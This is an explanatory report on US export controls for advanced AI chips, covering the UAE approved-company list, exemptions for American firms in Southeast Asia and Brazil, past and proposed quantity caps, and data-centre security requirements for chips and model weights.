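G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Core42 is its cloud business. BIS expects both to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. If they don't, they will have to apply for approval to stay on the list. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS did not define the phrase. It could mean moving the headquarters, selling a majority of the shares to Americans or setting up a new American parent company, and each would leave different people in control of the chips.

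A shipment of chips can go without a licence only if the ultimate consignee (the company that finally receives them) and every end user are on the list. For example, Microsoft cannot take delivery of servers in Abu Dhabi without a licence and hand them to an unlisted Emirati company to run.

Other companies can apply to join. The procedure is short:

1. The company asks BIS for an advisory opinion, a formal answer on how the rules apply to it. American companies outside the eight must do this too.
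2. Within 30 days, the Commerce Secretary decides whether to approve the company for AI chips, for Strategic Trade Authorization or for both, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The decision depends on US national security and foreign policy interests, including the company's record and its ability to comply.
3. BIS tells the company within five days and, if the answer is yes, begins to add it to the list.

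This is much faster than the 90 days allowed for an ordinary licence. The Commerce Secretary also does not have to consult the Defense or Energy departments about the UAE list, though both normally review licence applications. Some UAE companies had already built security and compliance systems to satisfy earlier authorisations, and Morgan Lewis expects those systems to shape what US officials look for in other applicants.

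Exporters still need a licence to sell to an approved company if the chips will go to a forbidden military use or to a company on the Entity List. They always need one to sell to companies without approval, including MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company with large interests in AI. BIS said it intended to review applications involving MGX favourably, but officials must still consider each transaction. The November 2026 rule abolished the worldwide licence requirement on which part of the UAE arrangement was based, but its summary lists no change for the UAE.

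### The reasons BIS gave

BIS justified the upgrade partly on military grounds. The United States had made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status that only India shared at the time. BIS also cited US-UAE cooperation against Iran and the armed groups it supports, and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran.

BIS also gave economic reasons. The UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and BIS put Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, some of it in AI. The rule also carries out part of a technology agreement the two governments made in May 2025.

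Most of this concerns the UAE's usefulness to the United States and has little bearing on whether chips will stay where exporters send them. A trillion dollars of investment gives the UAE's rulers something to lose if chips go missing, but it doesn't help them find the chips. BIS addressed diversion more directly when it called the UAE a regional leader in export controls and noted that the bureau keeps an export control officer there to work with local authorities. But it also recognised that smugglers might exploit the UAE's excellent transport links.

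Singapore is a trading hub with the same weakness, but BIS offered Singaporean companies no equivalent of Supplement No. 8 when it added the country to the licence list four months later. The Megaspeed affair explains some of the difference. The UAE's military help and money probably explain some of it too, since BIS named them as reasons.

BIS also gave no reasons for choosing particular companies. The choice of G42 most needed an explanation, because the company had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and agreed to remove it around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The change may well have been genuine, and US officials may have verified it. But BIS did not publish the evidence for its decision, so outsiders cannot compare G42 with a rejected applicant.

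Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington offers comparable treatment to other Gulf states or strategic partners. The rule appeals to BIS because it can reward a country diplomatically while most of that country's companies still need licences. It would reduce paperwork only slightly, since BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all goods, saving applicants a total of 25 hours and $950.

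### American companies in the five added countries

In November, BIS used a simpler exemption for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips for a company in these countries need no destination-based licence if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the shipments are reported.

Accounts differ on who must file the monthly reports. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file them. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exempt companies do. These may be the same company, as when an American cloud provider ships its own servers to Malaysia. But if a Taiwanese manufacturer ships the servers directly, the two accounts assign the duty to different companies. Morrison Foerster's account is probably the safer guide because it is more specific.

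As BIS summarised it, the exemption depends only on nationality and reporting, so a new American company qualifies on the same terms as Microsoft. This is more generous than the UAE rule, under which BIS named eight American companies and others must apply.

The exemption removes the licence requirement for the country but not the November control on remote access. An American company in Malaysia that wants chips in order to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies still needs a licence, unless the chips are for a commercial recommender system.

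### Three buyers in two places

Suppose Microsoft, G42 and a private local operator each want to order AI servers for a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The local operator has no Chinese parent and is not on any list. None of the three companies plans to serve Chinese customers.

| Buyer | Site in Abu Dhabi | Site in Johor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No licence: on the approved list | No licence: American company, with reporting |
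| G42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | Licence |
| Unlisted local operator | Licence, or apply to join the list | Licence |

Microsoft can order chips for both the Abu Dhabi and Johor sites at once. G42 can order for Abu Dhabi, but its approval covers only the UAE, so in Johor it is an ordinary foreign company. If it becomes a "U.S. company" and also meets the headquarters test, it will no longer need a licence in Johor either.

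In Abu Dhabi, the unlisted operator's supplier can apply for a licence for one order, or the operator can ask to join the list, which makes more sense if it plans to keep buying. In Johor there is no list to join, so the supplier has to seek a licence. If the operator had a Chinese parent, its supplier would need a licence for either site.

All three companies might build the same data centre, with the same security and customers. The differences in the table come from the companies' nationality and from US government decisions.

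### Headquarters as a measure of trust

The location of a company's headquarters matters because the government there can give orders to the parent company, which can pass them on to its subsidiaries. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. American companies, by contrast, have executives and records within reach of US courts. Exporters can also usually find out where a large company is based, but they would struggle to judge its intentions.

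These arguments are about which government has power over a company. They don't show that the company is honest, and a determined buyer can arrange its ownership in several ways to pass the test.

The crudest workaround is a shell company, which is registered and may have a bank account but does no real business. If a Chinese company openly owns a shell in Singapore, the test works, because the ultimate parent is in China. The test is much less reliable if the Chinese company pays a Singaporean to hold the shares, or owns nothing and places orders through a friendly trader, because the ownership papers then show no Chinese parent. Megaspeed has its headquarters in Singapore, so before November 2026 its address alone would not have meant that an exporter needed a licence.

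A minority investor may have substantial influence over a company without counting as its ultimate parent. Suppose a Chinese investor owns 49% of a Malaysian operator and a Malaysian family's holding company owns the other 51%. The holding company is presumably the ultimate parent, but the Chinese investor might also lend the operator money, choose its engineers and be its largest customer. In its May guidance, BIS didn't specify what percentage makes a shareholder a parent, or how to treat a company that several investors control together.

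BIS has used an ownership percentage elsewhere, in its Affiliates Rule of September 2025. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) explains that the rule extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List and a similar military list to any foreign company in which they own 50% or more. After trade talks with China, the White House agreed to suspend the rule for a year, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

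While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the automatic tests can miss a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List. Suppose that a Singaporean company on the Entity List wholly owns a company in Mexico. The Mexican company has no Chinese parent and Mexico is on neither country list, so no automatic test would stop a shipment, and the exporter would have to recognise the danger itself. Restoring the Affiliates Rule would close this gap, although evaders could still keep their ownership below the rule's fixed percentage.

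A company's headquarters or ownership can also change. Manus, an AI company that began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Such a move can take a company outside the test if its ultimate parent is also outside China, even if the founders and engineers are the same. If a Chinese company buys a Malaysian operator after the chips are delivered, the servers stay where they are and the original exporter may never hear of the sale. The operator's next order would need a licence because of its new parent, but the test does little about the chips it already has.

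The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed some of these weaknesses in November. To comply with the remote access control, exporters and data centres must now investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau, which could reveal the 49% investor. An operator that starts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies after its chips arrive must also get a licence. This is better than relying on headquarters alone, but it depends on private companies finding facts that others may be paid to hide.

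### The advantage for American cloud companies

The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that the exemption for American companies could give US cloud companies an advantage in Thailand while other operators face tighter controls. The commercial stakes are larger in Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

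The licence requirement will hurt some local companies more than others. A Malaysian landlord can still rent buildings to Microsoft or Google, because an American company will own the chips inside. A Malaysian cloud company that wants to own the chips and sell computing power will have to wait for a licence, and may lose customers in the meantime. Over time, this could leave Malaysian companies supplying land and electricity while American companies do the more profitable work.

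The security argument for the exemption is that the US government can more easily question and punish American companies, so a report from them may be enough. Exempting them also reduces the harm to the five countries, where construction would otherwise slow even more. Both points have some merit, but neither explains why a Japanese or German company needs a licence in Malaysia for chips that it can buy freely at home. BIS could have exempted companies from all A:5 countries, or at least from close allies, on the same reporting terms, and it has not explained why it exempted only American ones.

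The location of a buyer's headquarters is a better reason to scrutinise the buyer than to exempt it. US officials can correct the mistake of flagging a harmless Chinese-owned company when the exporter applies for a licence, but they don't review orders from exempt companies before the chips ship, so they wouldn't catch an American buyer that is careless about its customers.

A list of approved companies, open to applicants of any nationality, would partly provide the "trusted access" that Singapore wants. It would let a Singaporean or Thai operator prove its own reliability instead of being judged by Megaspeed's conduct. The UAE list shows that BIS can set up such a list, but also that access may depend on connections. The only two local companies that BIS approved in July were G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, and G42's cloud business.

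## Limits on quantity

Approving a company to buy AI chips does not settle how many it may have. The United States does not currently cap sales to any friendly country, though it has come close twice. BIS set a cap for most of the world in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and the Commerce Department planned stricter conditions for larger purchases in a draft of March 2026. Both were partly meant to limit the damage from trusting the wrong buyer, since officials might discover the mistake only after the buyer has installed 100,000 chips.

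### Why limit sales to a trusted country

The Biden administration wanted most of the computing power behind the most advanced AI to stay in the United States or with close allies. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "we do not offshore this critical technology".

The argument for limits is based on governments' power over data centres on their territory. A host government can cut off a data centre's electricity, order its staff to hand over data or seize the machines in a dispute, and a US export licence does little to prevent this once the chips are running. If American companies trained their best models mainly in the Gulf, for example, governments there could pressure Washington by threatening to interrupt the work. A country with very large clusters could also train leading models of its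 own.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, also argues that if the largest clusters spread abroad in stages, officials and developers have time to study the risks of each generation of models before many countries can produce it. Other countries could still use the models in the meantime, because BIS put no new restrictions on access through apps and programming interfaces.

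Keeping computing power in the United States raises good objections. American data centres compete for scarce electricity, so a company that cannot build abroad may build later or not at all. BIS itself accepted that US developers might need large clusters overseas, and might have to store models there to serve foreign customers well. Access through an app also won't satisfy a government that wants to keep its data within its borders or train a model in its own language without depending on an American company.

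The other reason for a cap is to limit the damage if chips are stolen or diverted. BIS argued that some risk of this remains even when it has vetted the buyer and the country is an ally with strong export controls. The damage depends on how many chips are lost, because a thousand cannot train a leading model but a very large cluster might. For comparison, xAI opened a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 2024.

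A cap's usefulness depends on which threat officials fear. If a friendly government falls or changes sides, a hostile government may gain control of every chip in the country at once, and a cap limits how many there are. A national cap helps much less against a few dishonest trading firms, since they could smuggle 5,000 chips out of a country that is allowed 50,000. Better checks on buyers would do more against smuggling.

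### The caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS set its caps in TPP, so the number of chips they allowed depended on the chip. The basic cap for a country in the middle tier was 790 million TPP, which converts to H100s as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The other limits convert in the same way.

| Who the limit applied to | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer using the exception for small orders, per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
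| All licensed buyers in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One national validated end user in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Once a country had used up its allocation, BIS would refuse further applications. The limit applied to installed chips, so a chip no longer counted once it failed or its owner moved it elsewhere or resold it.

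Companies that qualified for uncapped purchases in the 18 favoured destinations only had to certify how they would use the chips. The exporter sent that certificate to BIS once a buyer's total purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

A country's total computing power could exceed its "country cap." BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that when a company became a validated end user, its chips stopped counting against the country's allocation. Several validated companies could operate in the same country, each with its own allowance. Three of them could have had a total of 960,000 H100s in 2027, on top of the 50,000 for everyone else.

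Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes that small orders also did not count toward the national cap. Each company could have bought 1,700 H100s a year under this exception, so someone determined to evade the limit could have set up ten companies and bought 17,000. BIS tried to make this harder by excluding sales through distributors from the exception, requiring each buyer to certify its total for the year, and asking exporters to report shipments of more than about 200 H100s.

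The cap mainly affected buyers that BIS had not vetted, such as a new cloud company or a national laboratory. BIS said it wanted the limits to encourage companies to apply for validation and accept its security conditions.

BIS explained that it set the allowances for validated companies by estimating how large a cluster would be needed to train the most advanced models, then staying about 12 months, or one generation, behind that. It gave no comparable explanation for the national cap, which was the same for every country in the middle tier. The cap would have allowed India about one H100 for every 28,000 people and Malta one for every 11.

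The text was also unclear about how to count. BIS described the 790 million TPP as a cumulative limit for 2025 to 2027, but also said it would measure progress by adding up what it had licensed "in a given calendar year". If the limit applied to each year separately, a country might have received up to three times as much. *Computational Resource Control*, from IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, warned that ambiguities in how BIS had set the country and company allocations could make the rule hard to implement.

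### The share a company could place abroad

BIS set percentage limits for universal validated end users, the large companies that could build in many countries with one approval. These companies could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 favoured destinations, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. Companies headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of their total in the country.

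An American company that owned the equivalent of 1 million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would have needed at least four countries to use the full amount. A French company of the same size would have faced the same 25% and 7% limits, but could have kept all its chips in France.

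A percentage limit has an advantage over a fixed number because it grows with the industry. The percentage limits would also have rewarded companies for building in the United States, since each new data centre there would have let its owner build slightly more in countries such as Poland or India.

However, these limits favoured large companies. The American company could have placed 70,000 chips in Poland, more than the 50,000 that BIS allowed for all of the country's unvalidated buyers combined. A company with 10,000 chips could have placed only 700 there. This fits Alper and Nellis's report for Reuters that the rule sought to route most purchases through a handful of US cloud companies.

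Harithas (2025) describes the AI Diffusion Rule as an attempt to balance several competing aims in one formula. For example, the shares it set would have kept computing power in the United States and under American ownership, but a foreign government could reasonably have concluded that Washington wanted to protect its own companies from competition.

### What happens to a fixed cap as chips improve

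The number of chips allowed under a cap fixed in TPP is the cap divided by the TPP of each chip. The table gives this number for four generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The last two TPP figures are based on the advertised speed on 4-bit numbers, without the doubling for sparse calculations. For the GB300, that speed is about 15,000 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000.

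| Chip | Introduced | TPP of one accelerator | National cap (790 million TPP) | Small orders (26.9 million TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 158,000 chips | 5,400 chips |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 50,000 chips | 1,700 chips |
| GB200 | 2024 | 40,000 | 19,750 chips | 670 chips |
| GB300 | 2025 | 60,000 | 13,200 chips | 450 chips |

The TPP of a leading chip grew about twelvefold between 2020 and 2025, doubling roughly every 17 months. At that rate, a fixed TPP cap allows half as many of the newest chips every 17 months. By the end of 2027, the national cap would have covered about 5,000 of them. The small-order allowance already covers only about six racks of GB300s.

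The country would not lose computing power, because 13,200 GB300s have the same total TPP as 50,000 H100s. But it would fall behind others whose computing power was growing. By BIS's figures, the national cap was about a quarter larger than the allowance for one validated company early in 2025. By 2027 the company's allowance would have grown eightfold while the national cap stayed the same, so all the unvalidated buyers in a country together could have less than a sixth of what one validated company could.

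Measuring the cap in TPP also makes it tighter for some users. The GB300 has a higher TPP than the GB200 because it is faster on 4-bit numbers, but the two chips are about equally fast on 8-bit numbers. A laboratory that trains its models with 8-bit numbers would use 50% more of its allowance for each GB300 than for each GB200, for about the same speed.

BIS planned to review the allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, and could have raised them. But it gave no figures beyond 2027, so a company planning a data centre that would take three years to build could not know how many chips it would be able to install.

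### The computer export tiers of the 1990s

The US government had run into similar trouble with earlier limits. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for exports of high-performance computers, and it measured each computer's performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

Exporters could send any computer without a licence to tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia. They needed a licence to send computers above 10,000 MTOPS to tier 2, which included South Korea, Poland and Singapore. For tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing.

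Despite the limits, some computers soon went to the wrong buyers. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained IBM machines, and IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 to breaking export laws. Congress had already responded by requiring exporters to notify the government before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country.

Meanwhile, ordinary computers were reaching the thresholds. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, passed 2,000 MTOPS, and Apple used the export restrictions to advertise it as a weapon. Congress required the president to give it 180 days' notice before raising the notification threshold for tier 3, which slowed the response to such changes.

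Presidents Clinton and Bush repeatedly raised the limits. For civilian buyers in tier 3, the limit rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002, a 27-fold increase in six years. In 2002, a Chinese company could buy a computer far over the 1996 limit for buyers in Poland.

GAO criticised both the increases and the controls. In 1998 it reported that the four-tier system relied on a Stanford University study that lacked empirical evidence for a central claim, that the computers were too widely available for controls to remain practical. The study also did not assess how countries of concern might use the computers for military purposes. In 2002 GAO again found that the government had not properly justified an increase.

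In December 2000, GAO called the system ineffective because it controlled computers one at a time. A foreign buyer could link many weaker computers, none of which needed a licence, and get the performance of a stronger one.

By 2025 BIS had learned from this and added up the TPP of all the chips that a buyer or country received, so linking small machines would not have got around the cap. Data-centre chips are also easier to control than the desktop computers of 1999, because few companies make them and shops do not sell them. But consumer and data-centre chips overlap in performance. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, was already above the main threshold of 4,800 TPP when BIS set it in 2023.

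Numerical limits can still become outdated. The 1990s limits became too strict within a few years, and officials raised them mainly because computers had improved, without showing that the higher limits were safe. BIS would probably have faced the same pressure to raise its national cap. A cap that rises on a schedule, like the one for validated companies, avoids some of this pressure, but only if BIS correctly predicts how fast the industry will grow.

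### The draft of March 2026

In its next attempt, the Commerce Department used quantities to decide what conditions a buyer had to meet. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that on 26 February BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office for review. This was a new title for the project that had produced the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sent for review was probably the draft that Reuters and Bloomberg described a week later.

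Under the draft, companies would have needed US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). This would have included exports to close allies, which the AI Diffusion Rule had largely exempted. The table compares the Reuters account by Alper and Nellis with the details from Bloomberg that Tom's Hardware and TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) reported.

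| Size of purchase | Reuters | Bloomberg and reports based on it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 chips | Might need a licence. To be exempt, the exporter would monitor the chips and the buyer would run software that stops them being linked into a cluster | A simpler review, with some exemptions |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government | Permission from the Commerce Department before applying for a licence, disclosure of the buyer's business and possible site visits |
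| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export control officials as well | The same as for 100,000 |
| More than 200,000 chips | Investment in US AI data centres, or security guarantees | Security commitments from the host government and "matching" investment in US AI infrastructure |

Reuters and Bloomberg differ on when the buyer's government would have had to get involved. Reuters reported that the government would give assurances for purchases of up to 100,000 chips, while Bloomberg reported that it would be involved only above 200,000. For the largest purchases, Reuters presented investment and security guarantees as alternatives, but Bloomberg reported that the United States would require both. RANE, a risk analysis firm, put the top threshold higher in its summary of the Bloomberg report, at "several hundred thousand" chips. The reporters may have seen different versions of the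 draft, or may only have summarised it differently.

Reuters also refers only to "chips", while Bloomberg's figures are for Nvidia's GB300, which changes the thresholds a great deal. In TPP, 200,000 GB300s come to 12 billion, or about 760,000 H100s. That is 15 times the national cap in the AI Diffusion Rule and more than twice the largest allowance for a national validated end user. If the draft had counted chips of any kind, 200,000 H100s would have come under the same conditions with about a quarter of the computing power. A threshold in chips would also have loosened over time as each chip became more powerful, whereas a cap in TPP tightens.

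Few companies would have reached the top threshold soon, because it applied to one company's chips in one country. TrendForce compares it with the plans of NScale, a British data-centre company that expected to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 chips across four sites in the United States and Europe. The lower thresholds would have affected many more buyers. A Japanese company that wanted 2,000 GB300s would have needed permission from the Commerce Department before applying for a licence.

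Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, told Reuters that the rule could help address the diversion of chips to China and make the largest data centres more secure. But he called the licence requirements "overly broad" and said they raised concerns that the administration wanted to use them as leverage in negotiations with allies. The demand for investment supports that concern, because funding data centres in the United States doesn't make chips in allied countries harder to steal.

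The Commerce Department confirmed it was discussing new rules but denied it was returning to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it wanted to formalise the approach used in its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had both agreed to invest in the United States.

On 13 March, eight days after the first reports, the budget office's website showed that the department had withdrawn the draft. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the notice gave no details and that an administration official called any discussions of the proposal preliminary.

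### Which limits apply now

No country cap on AI chips is in force as of December 2026. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the worldwide licence requirement that the AI Diffusion Rule's caps depended on. Morrison Foerster identifies two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that survived, but neither limits how many chips a country can buy. The limits on the share of chips a company could place abroad are also gone.

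Officials can still limit quantities where buyers need a licence. When the Commerce Department approved chips for the Saudi company Humain in November 2025, it allowed up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, or about 2.1 billion TPP. Without a government agreement, the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all of Saudi Arabia's unvalidated buyers combined less than 40% of that amount by the end of 2027. Approved buyers in the UAE need no licence, so BIS does not set a quantity for each of their orders.

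The Bureau of Industry and Security's published formula for volume, in its January 2026 policy, applies to China and Macau, where exporters can send no more than half as much of a given chip as they sell in the United States. The November threshold of 12 million TPP covers remote use by Chinese companies, wherever the data centre is. In 2025, an Indian company with no Chinese parent faced the prospect of sharing a national allocation of 50,000 H100s. It can now buy as many chips for its own use as it can pay for and Nvidia can supply.

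## Security requirements for the data centre

A buyer approved for a large order may put billions of dollars' worth of equipment in one building. At about $30,000 each, the 70,000 H100s that a 100-megawatt site can run would cost $2.1 billion. The site may also hold AI models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Approving the buyer does not protect the equipment or the models from theft, bribed technicians or missile attacks.

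The chips, the models stored on them and the operation of the site face different threats, so a measure that protects one may do little for the others.

| What needs protection | Main threats | Measures that help |
|---|---|---|
| The chips | Theft in transit, secret resale, seizure by the host government | Guards, tracked deliveries, inventories, inspections |
| The models | Hackers, disloyal staff, compromised equipment | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data, staff vetting, bans on certain suppliers |
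| The operation of the site | Power cuts, sabotage, orders from the host government, war | Backup power, copies elsewhere, agreements between governments, air defence |

Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is harder to detect than theft of chips. An inspector can find the empty slot left by a stolen chip, but weights can be copied over a network while the original stays in place, so the owner may never notice. Even a very large model fits on a few ordinary disks. Export controls have dealt less with keeping sites running, because a wrecked data centre gives an adversary no computing power. But a shutdown would matter a great deal to customers, and to the US government if American companies came to depend on a foreign site.

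### What BIS asked of approved operators

BIS has written two sets of security requirements for data centres, both for validated end users, the companies it approves in advance.

In autumn 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly asked applicants to describe their own security. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), they had to explain how they guarded each site, which employees could enter it or log in to its systems, and how they would detect and report a break-in. The host government also had to give assurances that the technology would be safe. BIS mentioned "relevant NIST standards", set by the US standards agency, but did not say which level an applicant had to reach. A committee of officials would then set conditions to suit each site's risks. This was flexible, but applicants could not know in advance how much security would be enough.

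In guidelines attached to the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, BIS (2025) required data centres to meet a fixed security standard, FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for its own agencies. High is the strictest of its three main levels, for unclassified data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. It consists of about 400 measures from NIST's 800-53 catalogue, on subjects ranging from passwords to fire protection. BIS also listed nine measures by name, including one in which hired testers try to get into the building. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm each year that the site complied.

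Under the rules for the building, the core server areas could not have windows. The operator needed either guards patrolling around the clock or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response. The site also had to follow parts of the US Defense Department's construction standard for rooms where people handle secret intelligence.

The data centre's security measures protect both chips and models from intruders. To protect the chips in transit, the operator had to work with the supplier on a shipping plan, record who held the chips at each stage, count them on arrival and report any theft or loss to BIS within 30 days. At the end of the chips' working life, it had to dispose of them in a way that BIS could verify.

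BIS also wanted procedures to "prevent seizure of chips". A company can prepare for burglars, but it can't stop a host government that sends soldiers. At most, the operator could erase the models and shut down the machines before the soldiers reached them, but the government would still get the chips, most of which would still work.

### Keeping a model from leaking out

The guidelines set separate rules for the weights of the most advanced models. Operators had to store these weights on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave direct or indirect access to them.

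If an interface allowed enough data out for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed connection. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte, or a trillion bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the dividing line would be:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

A chatbot that sends each user 200 characters a second would reach that rate with about 300 users at once. Any popular service sends far more text, so it would have needed the narrow connection, which lets customers ask questions and receive answers but not copy files.

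The limit is useful because a hacker who gets into the system still has to get the data out. Copying 1 terabyte takes about 13 minutes over an ordinary, unrestricted data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 63,000 bytes per second it takes half a year, which gives defenders time to notice. But the limit does not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so the guidelines also covered staff.

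### Staff, suppliers and records

Anyone with unescorted access to the data centre needed vetting. Operators had to exclude people on US sanctions lists and people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country. People who had worked for a private company from one of those places could still get access after additional checks on their remaining ties. Operators also needed a programme for detecting insiders who might steal data or let others use the machines.

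The test looked at a person's past employers rather than their nationality, which is fairer and probably more useful, but it could still produce odd results. Lebanon is in D:5 and had compulsory military service until 2007. Many Lebanese people work in Dubai, and a Lebanese engineer who served as a conscript 20 years ago could have been barred from walking alone through a data centre there.

BIS also required operators to show that they did not depend on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies headquartered in Macau or D:5 countries. The ban also covered equipment on a US list of communications products that threaten national security, which includes products from Huawei and ZTE and some Chinese surveillance cameras. BIS excluded this equipment because all traffic in a data centre passes through its network, so a switch with a hidden weakness could let an intruder past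 many of the other defences.

The operator had to report its chips at each site twice a year, including any it had lost, moved or resold. It also had to keep records for five years and let US officials inspect them and its buildings. The 2024 version of the programme also required operators to report how they and their customers were using the computing power, but BIS dropped that requirement in 2025.

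BIS could withdraw approval from an operator that broke the rules and deny it more chips, but that threat is weak against one that already has all the chips it needs.

### Which requirements still apply

No data centre ever had to meet the AI Diffusion Rule's 2025 standard. GAO notes that certain provisions had a later compliance date of 15 January 2026. That was the deadline for the main requirements on buildings, cybersecurity and staff, but by then BIS had been refusing to enforce the rule for eight months.

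Morrison Foerster does not list the security guidelines among the parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that survived its rescission in November 2026, so operators should treat them as a useful model and not as binding law. The Bureau of Industry and Security created the 2024 programme separately and does not mention it in its summary of the November rule. In any case, that programme placed conditions only on companies that chose to apply.

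The November rule also ended the control on exporting model weights. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, that control initially covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. For the remaining models, a developer headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 favoured destinations could have sent weights to most countries without a licence, but only to a site that met the requirements on buildings, cybersecurity and staff.

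According to Morrison Foerster, BIS has removed the classification that the control depended on. An American company can therefore store its best model in Abu Dhabi or Jakarta without a licence under that control. Restrictions on dealing with sanctioned companies and certain military users still apply, but they do not set standards for physical security or cybersecurity.

Developers have strong commercial reasons to protect their models, since a rival could use a stolen copy. But a developer counts only its own losses. If a foreign army used a stolen model to find weaknesses in other countries' computer networks, most of the harm would fall on people who had no say in how the developer stored it.

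Today the binding US requirements come mainly from conditions in individual licences, which the government rarely publishes. A Thai operator may have to accept detailed security conditions to get its chips. A French operator needs no licence and faces no such conditions from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), though EU law imposes its own cybersecurity duties. In the UAE, companies apply for the approved list on the basis of their record and ability to comply, not a published technical standard. For chip sales to China, BIS publishes at least one requirement, that the company receiving the chips screen remote users rigorously, so an operator in an allied country might learn more about US expectations from the rules for China than from those for its own country.

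### What Gulf operators say they do

G42, the Emirati AI company on the UAE's approved list, describes its Regulated Technology Environment as a controlled setting for American chips that combines physical security, cybersecurity, export compliance and customer screening. The company presents it as a way to meet US licence conditions and as a model for other countries.

G42's American partner, Microsoft, has been somewhat more specific. When it invested in G42 in 2024, the two companies agreed on security terms that both governments helped to develop. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that year that developers could not yet keep a model's weights encrypted while the model was running. One alternative under consideration was a vault inside the data centre that would separate the chips and weights from the rest of the building and restrict access to them. News reports in December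 2024 said that the licence for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE required the company to keep out people from countries under a US arms embargo and people on the Entity List.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish those requirements or any inspection results.

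Evidence about security at these sites comes from the companies, the US government and independent sources. G42 and Microsoft have described their own systems. The US government has approved exports to them, which suggests that officials found the security acceptable, though the decision also had diplomatic and commercial motives. The independent evidence is the weakest of the three. Cloud companies often hold certificates such as ISO 27001, which show that an auditor has examined how a company manages security, but not that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

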